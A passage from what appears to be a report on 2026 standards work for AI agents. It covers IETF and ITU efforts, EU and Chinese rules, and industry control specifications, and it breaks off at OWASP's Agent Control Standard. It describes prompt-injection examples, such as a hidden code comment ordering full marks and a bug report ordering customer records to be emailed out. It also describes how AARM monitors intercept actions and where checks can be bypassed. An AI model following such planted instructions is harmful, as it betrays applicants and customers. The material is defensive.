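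In Linux Foundation projects, the maintainers make the decisions. Anyone can suggest a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the programmers responsible for the specification accept or reject it. They also divide the work among themselves. For example, the group that maintains MCP's rules for tasks can't work on sessions, because the project assigns those to a separate group on transports. Maintainers can move quickly because they don't need agreement from anyone outside the project.

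### The Vienna meeting on agent communication

The IETF's work on agent communication began with a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025. About 125 people attended in person and roughly as many joined online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). A charter proposed in January would have used existing protocols such as A2A as the "baseline" for a new agent protocol, as Raggett (2026) told a mailing list at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards. TLS started from SSL 3.0 in much the same way.

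In March, according to the Internet Society, the IETF held a session to review work on agents, including projects at the W3C and the Linux Foundation. The agenda in the IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* lists six separate proposals. One participant, Usama Sardar, complained that the organizers had dropped security as a topic.

By July, agents accounted for three of the five sessions on possible new work at the IETF's Vienna meeting (IETF (2026)). One of them, on 23 July, was about agent communication protocols, or "agentproto", and the IETF recorded 368 attendees. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, and the IETF's draft minutes give the results:

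| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
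| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These counts are not binding. The chairs use them to gauge opinion and then confirm any consensus on the mailing list.

The results look contradictory, since most people wanted a working group with a charter whose scope they had just rejected. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete". The discussion suggests another explanation, that many people wanted the IETF to do something smaller. Stephen Farrell would have dropped the plan for a general framework, and Brian Trammell wanted only the minimum set of functions that agents need and other programs don't.

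The last row is a bad sign for adoption, because the IETF can't make anyone use the protocols it publishes. The chairs added that question during the session and only 110 people answered, so the figure of 42 may understate the interest. Still, Netscape and Microsoft, which would have to build TLS into their browsers, had helped to design it, while the eight presenters in Vienna came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Someone from MCP proposed a change to the charter, but the IETF acknowledges in its slides that the group "cannot direct" the work on MCP and A2A.

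### MCP drops sessions while others propose them

Much of the disputed scope concerned a new session layer. Suppose the booking agent is uploading a scanned passport to the hotel company when the Northfold engineer tells it to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" (the presenters' example). The cancellation has to go ahead of the upload and reach the hotel agent and every program working for it, without affecting the flight. The presenters argued that existing web connections can't do this. HTTP treats each request separately, and WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, can't give one message priority or close only part of a conversation. Their session layer would sit beneath MCP and A2A and arrange the participants in a tree, so that a failure or cancellation in one branch need not affect the others.

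MCP was moving in the opposite direction. Its revision of 28 July, five days after the meeting, removed sessions from the protocol. Before that, if the bank ran ten copies of its server to handle demand, the copy that issued a client's session number held that client's information. The bank had to send the client's later requests to the same copy or have all ten share their records. Each request now carries the information the server needs, so any copy can answer it. If a job spans several requests, the server can return a reference number, which the agent sends back with its next request.

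Maxwell Gerber asked in the meeting's chat how a new session layer would work with a protocol that was about to abandon sessions. Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that this made no difference to the new layer. He is right about the technology, because a browser can already send independent requests over a connection that stays open, and agents could do the same.

Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild them on an IETF protocol when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Jonathan Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulty in combining sessions with large numbers of servers showed the need for a new protocol. But MCP's maintainers had avoided this difficulty by removing sessions, so they had less reason to adopt another group's protocol.

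A smaller proposal seems more likely to succeed. A2A already has an identifier shared by agents working toward the same goal, and Trammell suggested that the IETF could define exactly what such an identifier means. Ted Hardie wanted the charter to focus on passing context between organizations, which would reassure MCP and A2A developers that the IETF did not plan to replace their protocols.

Even this version is difficult because the context would probably include permissions. Farrell expected authorization information to accumulate as a job passed from agent to agent, and said nobody had yet shown that agents could handle it safely. Farrell would wait for a working demonstration before deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

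### A narrow charter for finding agents

Northfold's agent has to find another agent before it can send it a job. Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026) wrote in *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* that companies relied on proprietary directories or set up connections by hand. A session on DAWN took place in Vienna on 21 July.

Participants disagreed about how widely a search for agents should reach. Finding a printer in an office is a problem with well-tested solutions, while finding every agent on the internet that can translate French is closer to running a search engine. Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable. Sardar objected to leaving trust out of the plan, because some of the agents found at that scale would be malicious. Eric Rescorla complained that the group would solve the easy part and had "no plan to solve anything difficult".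 At the end, Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, was unsure whether a working group would follow (IETF (2026)).

The organizers then narrowed the plan, and DAWN came to stand for Discovery of Agents With Names. On 31 August, Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked a draft of the charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). He asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery on the whole internet. The draft also said the DAWN group would "consider" the confidentiality and integrity of the information it handled, and he asked whether that meant the group could ignore them.

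The charter that the IETF had approved by 22 October is clearer on both points. It limits discovery to three settings, which are a local network such as a shop's, a single organization, and parties that already have a trust relationship. The group must now protect the integrity of discovery information, so that nobody can alter a reply on its way to the client. That requirement no longer covers confidentiality, although the charter elsewhere requires the group to use existing protocols for any privacy it needs. Unless the group decides to prevent it, an eavesdropper might still learn which agents Northfold is looking for.

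The charter excludes:

- catalogs of what agents can do
- searches across the wider internet
- communication after the first discovery
- management of agents' identities
- methods for deciding which agents to trust.

Northfold's agent could therefore use DAWN to find the testing company's agent and learn that it uses A2A, but Northfold could not use DAWN to check whether the testing company does honest work. An attacker could also publish intact information about a fake agent with a similar name.

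Excluding some subjects from the charter made it easier to approve and reduced the risk that DAWN would duplicate the work of the OAuth and WIMSE groups. Even so, an earlier IETF draft gave December 2027 as the target date for sending the protocol to the steering group. By then many companies may have settled on their own directories.

### The November meeting in San Francisco

The IETF was still considering agentproto after Vienna. The area director promised a new mailing list, and the chairs invited people to rewrite the charter. DAWN's October charter names agentproto among the groups DAWN should coordinate with, and the agenda for a November session on auditing lists agentproto as related work (IETF). Neither mention proves that agentproto had become a working group.

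*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested the auditing session in May. The IETF declined the request in July but later accepted it for November. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, and excluded presentations of draft solutions so that participants would discuss the problem first.

Flanagan thinks liability may be the best reason to identify agents. If the booking agent spends too much, someone has to establish who pays. For other purposes, proof of permission may be enough, and it need not reveal who gave the permission.

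By November the work was divided roughly as follows:

| What Northfold needs to know | Where people are working on it |
|---|---|
| Where is the testing company's agent, and which protocol does it use? | DAWN |
| Is this really that agent? | WIMSE |
| What may it do with our code? | OAuth |
| How do we send it a job? | A2A, at the Linux Foundation |
| How do we keep one job together across several agents? | Proposed for agentproto; partly covered by A2A |
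| Who was responsible for what, afterwards? | Proposed for AUDIT |
| Should we trust the testing company's agent? | Outside DAWN's charter; several ITU projects |

These tasks could fit together as layers, but when one group's charter excludes a task, no other group has to take it up. The agentproto proposal also excluded the security of agents' behavior. Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol could at least send signals to help applications detect fake calls and other misuse.

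### The ITU's programme and its letter to the IETF

Study Group 17 has taken on much more than DAWN. In June 2026 it had 25 work items related to agents, according to ITU-T. Eight were already under way, and the group started the other 17 at its meeting that month. One concerns trust scores, tied to agents' verified identities, that agents could exchange. Such scores might help with the last row of the table. Others concern agents in public health services and mobile networks, and weaknesses in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents. The group had approved none of these texts by the end of the meeting, and only one, on the security of AI systems in general, had reached the stage where the ITU consults governments.

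Some of the items seem to overlap. One would set security requirements for AI agents, while another would set a security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents. Others deal with how agents call tools and with access to AI services, subjects that MCP and OAuth already cover in part.

The ITU described this programme to the IETF in a liaison statement, a formal letter from one standards body to another. Study Group 17 approved the letter on 26 June and asked for action by 31 August. The study group wanted the IETF's steering group to map the IETF's work against the 25 items in a table, because the steering group knows that work best. It also invited IETF participants to join a new focus group on trust and identity, and asked to present its results in Vienna.

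Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, spoke at both Vienna sessions. At agentproto, Taddei suggested building on ITU work and asked the group not to redefine identity terms that others were already defining. At the DAWN session, Taddei had five points about the charter, but time was short and a chair asked for them by email. The approved charter provides for coordination with external standards bodies "as necessary" but doesn't name any.

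A liaison statement can reveal duplicated work while texts are still easy to change, but it doesn't oblige the other body to change anything. The mapping would also be hard to keep accurate, because many of the ITU's items were little more than a paragraph of intentions in June and IETF drafts expire after about six months unless renewed. Only people with an ITU account can open the six supporting documents the ITU attached, so many IETF participants could not compare the details themselves.

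Even if the IETF started from the ITU's guidelines on agent identity, both bodies would keep writing their own texts. ISO, by contrast, simply adopted the Common Criteria editors' drafts.

The ITU's texts could matter even if few programmers follow them, because governments sometimes turn its recommendations into national rules. A government that wanted its own identity system for agents could cite an ITU text in a trade dispute over goods, much as China might have cited ISO if ISO had adopted WAPI.

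### Fragmentation or early experimentation?

The presenters at agentproto warned that agents would become fragmented without shared protocols. Suhas Nandakumar, who builds such systems, said developers had to write custom code to connect dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages. Grace Rachmany suggested that "fragmentation" could equally be early experimentation, and wasn't sure that the IETF was the place to define frameworks.

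If Rachmany is right, some of the competing designs should merge or disappear as developers learn what works. There are signs of this. IBM's protocol had already merged into A2A, and by July three of the six people on the March agenda (Cullen Jennings, Arashmid Akhavain and Kehan Yao) were presenting the same proposal. But those three were combining plans, which is much easier than combining products that customers already use.

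Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, gives another reason for calm: the W3C and the IETF directly duplicate less of each other's work than the names of their groups might suggest. Even within the IETF, groups with similar names can do different work. AIPREF is writing a way for publishers to say whether AI systems may train on their content, while Web Bot Auth is working on verifying who is visiting a website, so a newspaper could use both.

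The argument is weaker for communication between agents. The W3C hosts a community group on agent protocols, whose reports are not W3C standards. According to Chang (2025), members agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that agents must authenticate each other to prevent an attacker from intercepting their messages. WIMSE is working on the same problem. Chang (2025) also reports that the group had discussed using an existing OpenID standard with A2A and had helped members prepare for the IETF's meeting in Montreal. The group may therefore reuse other bodies' work, at least for authentication.

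Much of this coordination depends on people who belong to several groups. The request for the July session, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, said that information would pass between the IETF and outside projects through shared participants. In Vienna, Sam Betts reported that the Agentic AI Foundation was working on a taxonomy and hoped that agentproto would adopt its terms. These contacts help spread news and vocabulary, but each body still makes its own decisions. Gerber told the Vienna meeting that MCP was about to drop sessions, but nobody there had the authority to make its maintainers delay the change.

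## 2026: legal requirements in the European Union and China

Unlike anyone at the Vienna meeting, lawmakers can order a company to change its product. But the laws in the European Union and China are general, and technical committees work out much of what they mean in practice. Whether one agent can satisfy both sets of laws therefore depends heavily on standards and guides that were still in draft for much of 2026.

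Two EU laws matter most for agents. The AI Act of 2024 has its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), also from 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

The CRA requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity", which doesn't tell a programmer much. Harmonised standards fill in the detail. The AI Act's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is going through the usual steps:

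1. The European Commission asks for standards on particular legal requirements. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
2. A joint committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies collect comments and vote. Germany's comment period ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
4. The committee deals with the comments, and CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
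5. The Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements and cites it in the Official Journal.
6. Companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity. If an inspector questions their product, the inspector has to show that it breaks the law despite meeting the standard. Without the standard, the company has to prove its case.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and the Commission can restrict it further. In January 2025, the Commission cited EN 18031, the standard for internet-connected radio equipment, but withheld the presumption from devices that let their owners go without a password.

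CEN and CENELEC members normally adopt a European standard as a national standard without changes. The members include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the same text can become a national standard outside the EU, although the presumption of conformity does not extend there.

The two organizations have struggled to finish the AI Act standards. In September 2025 their technical board postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause gave priority to the legally necessary standards, but work on any separate European standard for agents had to wait.

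### Article 15 and its draft standard

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists five problems that companies must guard against where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows this list closely and gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks for each problem.

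A coding agent is not normally high-risk. But suppose the German machine builder uses Northfold's agent to grade programming tests from job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Article 15 would apply. One applicant hides an instruction in a comment in the code, telling the agent to award full marks. Under the draft, Northfold would deal with this roughly as follows:

1. It describes where the agent works and what needs protection, such as the applicants' scores.
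2. It identifies the weakness, which is that the model may treat a comment as an instruction.
3. It links the weakness to a threat. The draft's name for this one is indirect prompt injection.
4. It decides whether the risk is serious enough to need action.
5. It chooses measures. It might strip out comments before the agent reads the code and have a person check surprising scores.
6. It tests them, including with people who play the part of attackers.
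7. It documents the risks, measures and test results.

For step 5, the draft lets a company replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another one, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. This makes a clash with foreign requirements less likely, but two companies could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

The draft has no clause specifically about agents, their tools or their permissions, and its clause on generative AI takes up only about one of more than fifty pages. The AI Act itself doesn't define an agent. The July 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mention "Agentic AI" only under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of technologies that assessment bodies can apply to cover.

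The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 11 September 2026 | The CRA's duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
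| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's other requirements for products |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that AI in machinery now follows a separate path, in which the Commission will write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine builders can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery law. If a machine builder ever puts an agent in charge of an emergency stop, the same standard could therefore be used under both laws.

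### The Cyber Resilience Act and the EN 40000 series

The CRA applies to Northfold if it sells its agent as software that customers install, such as an extension for a code editor. If customers only use the agent through a website, the CRA may not apply. This reading comes from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026), a legal analysis that covers the rules for nine kinds of agent.

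The Commission requested 41 standards to support the CRA. One is a framework standard, 14 cover security measures for all products, and 26 cover particular types of product, such as browsers and firewalls. The general ones form the EN 40000 series. CEN and CENELEC sent the vocabulary out for comment in October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, 2025), and drafts on general principles and on handling flaws followed. Other parts will cover ordinary software security, such as logins, encryption and safe default settings.

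None of the 26 product standards covers AI agents. The group writing the browser standard excluded browsers with built-in agents because it thought the technology too new and unsettled to standardize. That view is reasonable, but the CRA still applies to the makers of these browsers, and they have no specific standard to follow.

Most of the general security standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the CRA's product requirements apply. Nannini and colleagues expect the presumption of conformity to take effect 6 to 12 months after the standards are published. If they are right, Northfold will have to prove its compliance without relying on the standards for about 5 to 11 months.

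The AI Act standards are more likely to be ready in time. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the most advanced of them in the last quarter of 2026. With a similar delay, the Commission could cite those standards by the time the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Without the postponement, companies would have had to meet Article 15 while its standard was still a draft. Nannini and colleagues warned of a long "standards-free zone" under both laws at once, but since the July amendments the problem arises mainly under the CRA.

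### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI, which wrote the consumer device standard behind many national labels, has also published a general standard for AI security, EN 304 223. Like the device standard, it builds on a British code of practice. Its 13 principles follow an AI system from design to disposal:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| **Design** | 1. Make staff aware of AI threats. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Assess threats and manage risks. 4. Keep people responsible for the system. |
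| **Development** | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
| **Deployment** | 10. Inform users and others the system affects. |
| **Maintenance** | 11. Provide security updates. 12. Monitor the system's behavior. |
| **End of life** | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

The standard suits agents fairly well, though it was not written specifically for them. Principle 7 would lead Northfold to check the tools that its agent loads, and following principle 12 might reveal that the agent had started sending files to an unfamiliar address. A talk at ETSI's October 2026 security conference, listed as ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026), presented the standard as a baseline for dealing with agentic AI.

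EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one, so following it gives no presumption of conformity under either law. The Commission did not request it for the AI Act.

Northfold could therefore face three European texts for one agent:

| Text | When Northfold would need it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| **EN 40000 series** | It sells the agent as installed software | Presumption under the CRA, once cited |
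| **prEN 18282** | It sells the agent for a high-risk use | Presumption under Article 15 of the AI Act, once finished and cited |
| **EN 304 223** | A customer asks for it | None under either law |

Other laws may also apply, depending on what the agent does. If it reads personal data, Northfold and its customers must follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority advises against letting an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people, unless a human oversees it. The agent that grades applicants would combine all three.

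### How much work do the two EU laws duplicate?

Nannini and colleagues argue that a coding agent sold as installed software must meet both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Separate committees are writing the standards for the two laws on different schedules. Nobody had published a mapping between the two sets of standards, so companies would have to work out for themselves how the requirements fit together.

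This overstates the burden for an ordinary coding agent. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the paper's table doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk. For coding agents, the table lists the AI Act's transparency duties and the CRA. If Northfold sells its agent just for fixing bugs, then of the two laws, only the CRA sets security requirements for it.

The argument is stronger for the agent that grades applicants, because both laws apply to it, but the standards still mostly cover different risks. prEN 18282 focuses on threats specific to AI and excludes conventional cybersecurity, which the EN 40000 series covers. Northfold would use prEN 18282 for instructions hidden in a job applicant's code and the EN 40000 series for its update system.

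The CRA also allows one declaration to count under both laws. The law treats a high-risk system that meets the CRA's security requirements as meeting Article 15 too, but only as far as the company's CRA declaration covers what Article 15 requires. Nannini and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe CRA compliance as substituting for AI Act compliance. Northfold could avoid a second declaration on cybersecurity, but it would still have to show that its agent can withstand prompt injection.

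The missing mapping matters most where conventional and AI security meet. Suppose Northfold lets its agent read a company's files but not delete them. This could count as ordinary access control, which belongs in the EN 40000 series, or as a defense against prompt injection, which belongs in prEN 18282. If both committees cover it, Northfold may have to document the same safeguard twice. If each leaves it to the other, neither standard will include instructions for it. From the working drafts of January 2026, Nannini and colleagues expected prEN 18282 to cover agents' permissions. The May draft has no clause on permissions, so a gap now seems at least as likely as duplication.

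EU institutions have planned some help with overlapping requirements. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report on how the AI Act's standards relate to one another, although the report will contain no requirements or guidance. The July amendments also require the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with other product laws, so that companies can avoid repeating tests. But the amendments refer to a fixed list of laws that doesn't include the CRA, whose overlap with the AI Act matters most for agent security.

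Neither set of standards solves the problem of testing an agent that can combine its tools freely. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can use them in up to *k*ⁿ sequences. With 20 tools and five steps, that is 3.2 million, too many to test one by one. The number is even less certain if the agent finds new tools after Northfold has assessed it. Like David C, Nannini and colleagues want limits enforced outside the model. For example, an agent that only summarizes email should have no connection that lets it send or delete messages.

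### Standards and practice guides in China

China has three kinds of text that matter here, with different legal force:

- **Mandatory national standards**, marked GB. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail them. One such standard, GB 45438, has set rules for labeling AI-generated content since September 2025.
- **Recommended national standards**, marked GB/T. Companies can choose whether to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.
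- **Practice guides**, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 can publish faster than a national standard. They contain advice and are not national standards.

A recommended standard can be less optional than its name suggests. China's Cybersecurity Law requires organizations to protect their systems according to how much harm a failure would cause. The main requirements for each level of protection are in a recommended standard, GB/T 22239. Officials and evaluators use it to judge whether an organization has obeyed the law, so the Chinese retailer could hardly ignore it. An EU harmonised standard works somewhat similarly, but EU law specifies what a company gains by following it, and the company has a clearer right to use other methods.

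China's first guidance on agents came in response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Users can give it many plugins and let it act on their computers. Many people had installed it in ways that exposed it directly to the internet, Cui (2026) notes in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. On 22 March, China's national computer emergency response center and a cybersecurity association published guidance for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advised ordinary users to run the agent on a separate device or a virtual machine, according to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026). An attacker who takes over the agent there has a harder time reaching the user's main files.

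TC260 followed with a draft practice guide on 31 March and accepted comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) lists measures for installing, configuring, using and removing such agents. The draft also covers cloud security, the supply chain and oversight within organizations.

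Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) warns of the "shadow agent". An employee of the Chinese retailer might install OpenClaw on a work laptop without telling anyone, connect it to the company's email, and later change jobs. The retailer can't limit or monitor an agent it doesn't know about, and the agent may keep its access after the employee leaves. It therefore makes sense for the guidelines to cover removal as well as installation.

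TC260's draft advises those who deploy and use agents, while Europe's CRA and Article 15 place most of their duties on the companies that make them. The two could therefore be used together, with Northfold building the agent to European requirements and the retailer installing and running it along the lines of the Chinese guide. The draft addresses open-source agents like OpenClaw, so it may not formally cover Northfold's commercial product, but much of its advice would apply equally well.

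China's process is also faster than the European Union's. TC260 allowed two weeks for comments, while Germany allowed two months for prEN 18282. China could publish advice while people were still installing OpenClaw for the first time. The longer European process gives companies more time to spot requirements that would conflict with foreign rules.

### One coding agent under both systems

Suppose Northfold sells the same installed coding agent to the German machine builder and the Chinese retailer. The retailer has millions of customers, and the agent sometimes sees their data when it tests the retailer's software.

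| Requirement | European Union | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limiting damage** | Products must reduce the impact of an attack | Official advice is to isolate agents | Shared |
| **Cryptography** | State-of-the-art encryption, with no required algorithm | Approved Chinese algorithms for important systems | Duplicated |
| **Data location** | Personal data may leave the EU with safeguards | Large collections of personal data must stay in China | In conflict if Northfold uses one central database |
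| **Logs** | Products must be able to record security events; at least six months' storage for high-risk uses | At least six months' storage of network logs | Shared |
| **Incident reporting** | First report within 24 hours | Within 4 hours for serious incidents, 2 days for flaws | Duplicated, with a possible conflict over unpublished flaws |
| **Assessment** | Self-assessment for most software | Chinese evaluators for important systems | Duplicated |

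For cryptography, Northfold can build in both AES and SM4, a Chinese cipher that began as part of WAPI, and choose between them through each customer's settings. A 2021 document in the IETF's RFC series describes how to use SM4 with TLS, though the IETF does not endorse doing so. Northfold would have to test both ciphers and might need Chinese approval for one, but it could still sell a single product.

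Rules on where data is stored are harder to meet. Chinese law requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies with large amounts of personal data to store that data in China, and they generally need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. If Northfold keeps every customer's sessions on a server in Frankfurt, the retailer may be unable to use the agent legally. But Northfold can meet both sets of rules with a single product by designing the agent to store each customer's data in that customer's own region.

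The EU and Chinese rules on logs are largely compatible. The CRA requires products to record security events but also to let users switch this off. China's Cybersecurity Law requires the retailer to keep network logs for at least six months. Northfold can include the switch, and the retailer can leave recording on. The AI Act also sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but it sets no fixed limit that would rule out six months.

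Incident reporting is the most serious difficulty. If attackers exploit a flaw in the agent, Northfold must send a first warning to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours, and a fuller report within 72 hours. In China, an ordinary company such as the retailer has four hours to report a serious incident, and software makers must also report flaws within the two-day deadline. A company can do all of this if it has staff who can meet several deadlines at once. In Europe, a proposed single reporting point for several laws might reduce the work, but the proposal was still under negotiation in July 2026.

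EU and Chinese rules could conflict over who may learn about a flaw. China's 2021 rules bar people who look for flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If the retailer finds a flaw in Northfold's agent, it can tell Northfold, which can tell ENISA. But suppose Northfold's team in Shanghai discovers that attackers are exploiting an open-source library inside the agent. The CRA requires Northfold to report this in Europe within 24 hours. Northfold makes the agent but not the library, so it is unclear whether the Shanghai team may share the details with the German office. A cautious lawyer might advise the team to wait for Chinese approval, which could easily take longer than the CRA allows.

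Neither assessment would replace the other. Northfold could probably assess its coding agent itself under the CRA, because most software doesn't need an outside assessor. The Chinese retailer would need a licensed Chinese evaluator if the agent became part of one of its more important systems. That evaluator would examine the retailer's whole system, so even a European certificate for the agent would cover only part of the evaluation.

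### Would separate regional versions help?

Northfold could adapt its agent in roughly three ways, each more expensive than the last. The first is to keep one product and change the settings for each country, which is enough for cryptography and logs. The second is to run separate servers in China, which would settle most questions about data location. Northfold would then have to pay for the extra servers and the people to maintain them, and it could no longer study all its customers' sessions together to spot an attack.

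The most expensive choice is a separate Chinese product with its own model and code. Northfold might need a different model anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered theirs in China. Models differ in how vulnerable they are to prompt injection, so Northfold would have to repeat its tests for each one. If it releases an update every month, it would run 24 rounds of tests a year instead of 12. A large company could afford this, but a small one might give up one of the two markets.

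Separate versions would help less with the reporting problem, because they would probably still share many libraries. A flaw in a shared library would affect both products, and the Shanghai team would be just as unsure whom it may tell. Northfold could move its search for flaws out of China, but it would lose testers who know the Chinese product well.

The machine builder might also worry that a Chinese ministry could learn of a flaw before Northfold has fixed it. Northfold could remove that concern only by making a Chinese product that shares almost no code with its other products, and it would then be running almost two separate companies.

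## 2026: industry control lists, certificates and the mappings between them

Northfold could give up on China, but it can't turn away every customer that wants proof of security. No law specifies what that proof should be for its American bank customer, so the bank can choose from control lists, technical specifications and certificates that industry groups and one startup have published since 2025. The retailer or the machine builder might choose differently.

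The Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS project whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published the most general of these texts. Its three principles of July 2025 call for agents that are accountable to humans, bounded and resilient, and transparent enough for others to verify. The coalition has also published a paper on agent identity. The principles are useful for planning, but they are so broad that an auditor could hardly fail Northfold for not meeting them.

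The Cloud Security Alliance, which also published the MAESTRO threat model, went into much more detail. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains, from prompt injection to the physical security of data centers. It has separate instructions for model developers, application developers, cloud companies and customers, so the bank and Northfold can see which of them should act. A company can answer 320 questions about itself and enter the result in a public registry, or pay for an outside audit.

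### How AARM stops an action before it runs

The alliance also hosts Autonomous Action Runtime Management, or AARM, a specification for products that check what an agent is about to do. Vanta, which sells compliance software, donated it in April, according to *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026). *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) assumes that an attacker may already have fooled the model, and therefore treats the model, its memory and everything the model reads as untrusted.

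Suppose a bank engineer asks Northfold's agent to fix a bug, and a hidden instruction in the bug report tells the agent to email customer records to an outside address. A product that follows AARM would handle it roughly like this:

1. It intercepts the call to the email tool before anything leaves the bank.
2. It looks up the session so far. The engineer asked for a bug fix, and the agent has since opened a file that the bank labels as personal data.
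3. It checks the bank's fixed rules. These always forbid some actions, such as deleting a production database, but they allow email.
4. It compares the email with the engineer's request. Fixing a bug doesn't require sending customer records to a stranger, so it blocks the call.
5. It writes a signed receipt that records the action, who was behind it, the decision and the reason.

An ordinary access check would have let the email through, because the agent is allowed to read the file and to send email, and only the combination is suspicious.

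The product can also change the action's inputs, ask a person to approve it, or defer it. For instance, if an agent starts replacing passwords outside the usual maintenance hours, the product can defer the change until it has more information. It must block a deferred action that times out and hold back later actions that depend on it.

Step 4 is the hardest to standardize. Errico suggests measuring how far an agent has drifted from its task:

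*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cos(*e*(*r*₀), *e*(*a*ₙ))

Here *r*₀ is the user's original request, *a*ₙ is the agent's *n*th action, and *e* turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 if the two are similar and close to 0 if they are unrelated, so an action with a cosine of 0.9 gets a distance of 0.1. Legitimate steps can also get a large distance, because repairing a login page may require changing a file the engineer never mentioned. Errico recommends this measurement but doesn't require it, and sets no universal threshold, so two products could both follow AARM and treat the same email differently.

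Where the check runs also matters. A gateway between the agent and its tools can inspect every MCP call, but it misses commands that the agent runs directly on the computer. Code inside the agent's software can inspect more, though a bug could bypass it. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it records only low-level operations such as opening a file, which don't show whether an email fits the engineer's request. Errico therefore doesn't let vendors claim conformance based on such a monitor alone. If the agent runs on Northfold's servers, the bank can use none of these and has to rely on whatever checkpoint Northfold provides.

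To conform to version 1.0, published as *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a product must meet the first six requirements for AARM Core or all nine for AARM Extended. The vendor must run the product with real agents, test it, and send the evidence to the AARM working group. In August Airia (2026) announced that its gateway had joined a "select group" of conforming products. The wording still needs work, because Errico's paper requires receipts to identify the person, the service account and the agent, while the requirement in version 1.0 mentions only the agent. A product could meet that requirement without recording which engineer asked for the action.

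### Could one product satisfy both AARM and OWASP's standard?

OWASP's Agent Control Standard (ACS) covers the connection between an agent and the program that checks it. Fogel (2026), whose company, Pillar Security, helped found ACS, says it became public on 27 May 2026. In September, OWASP (2026) announced the donation of ACS to its generative AI project.

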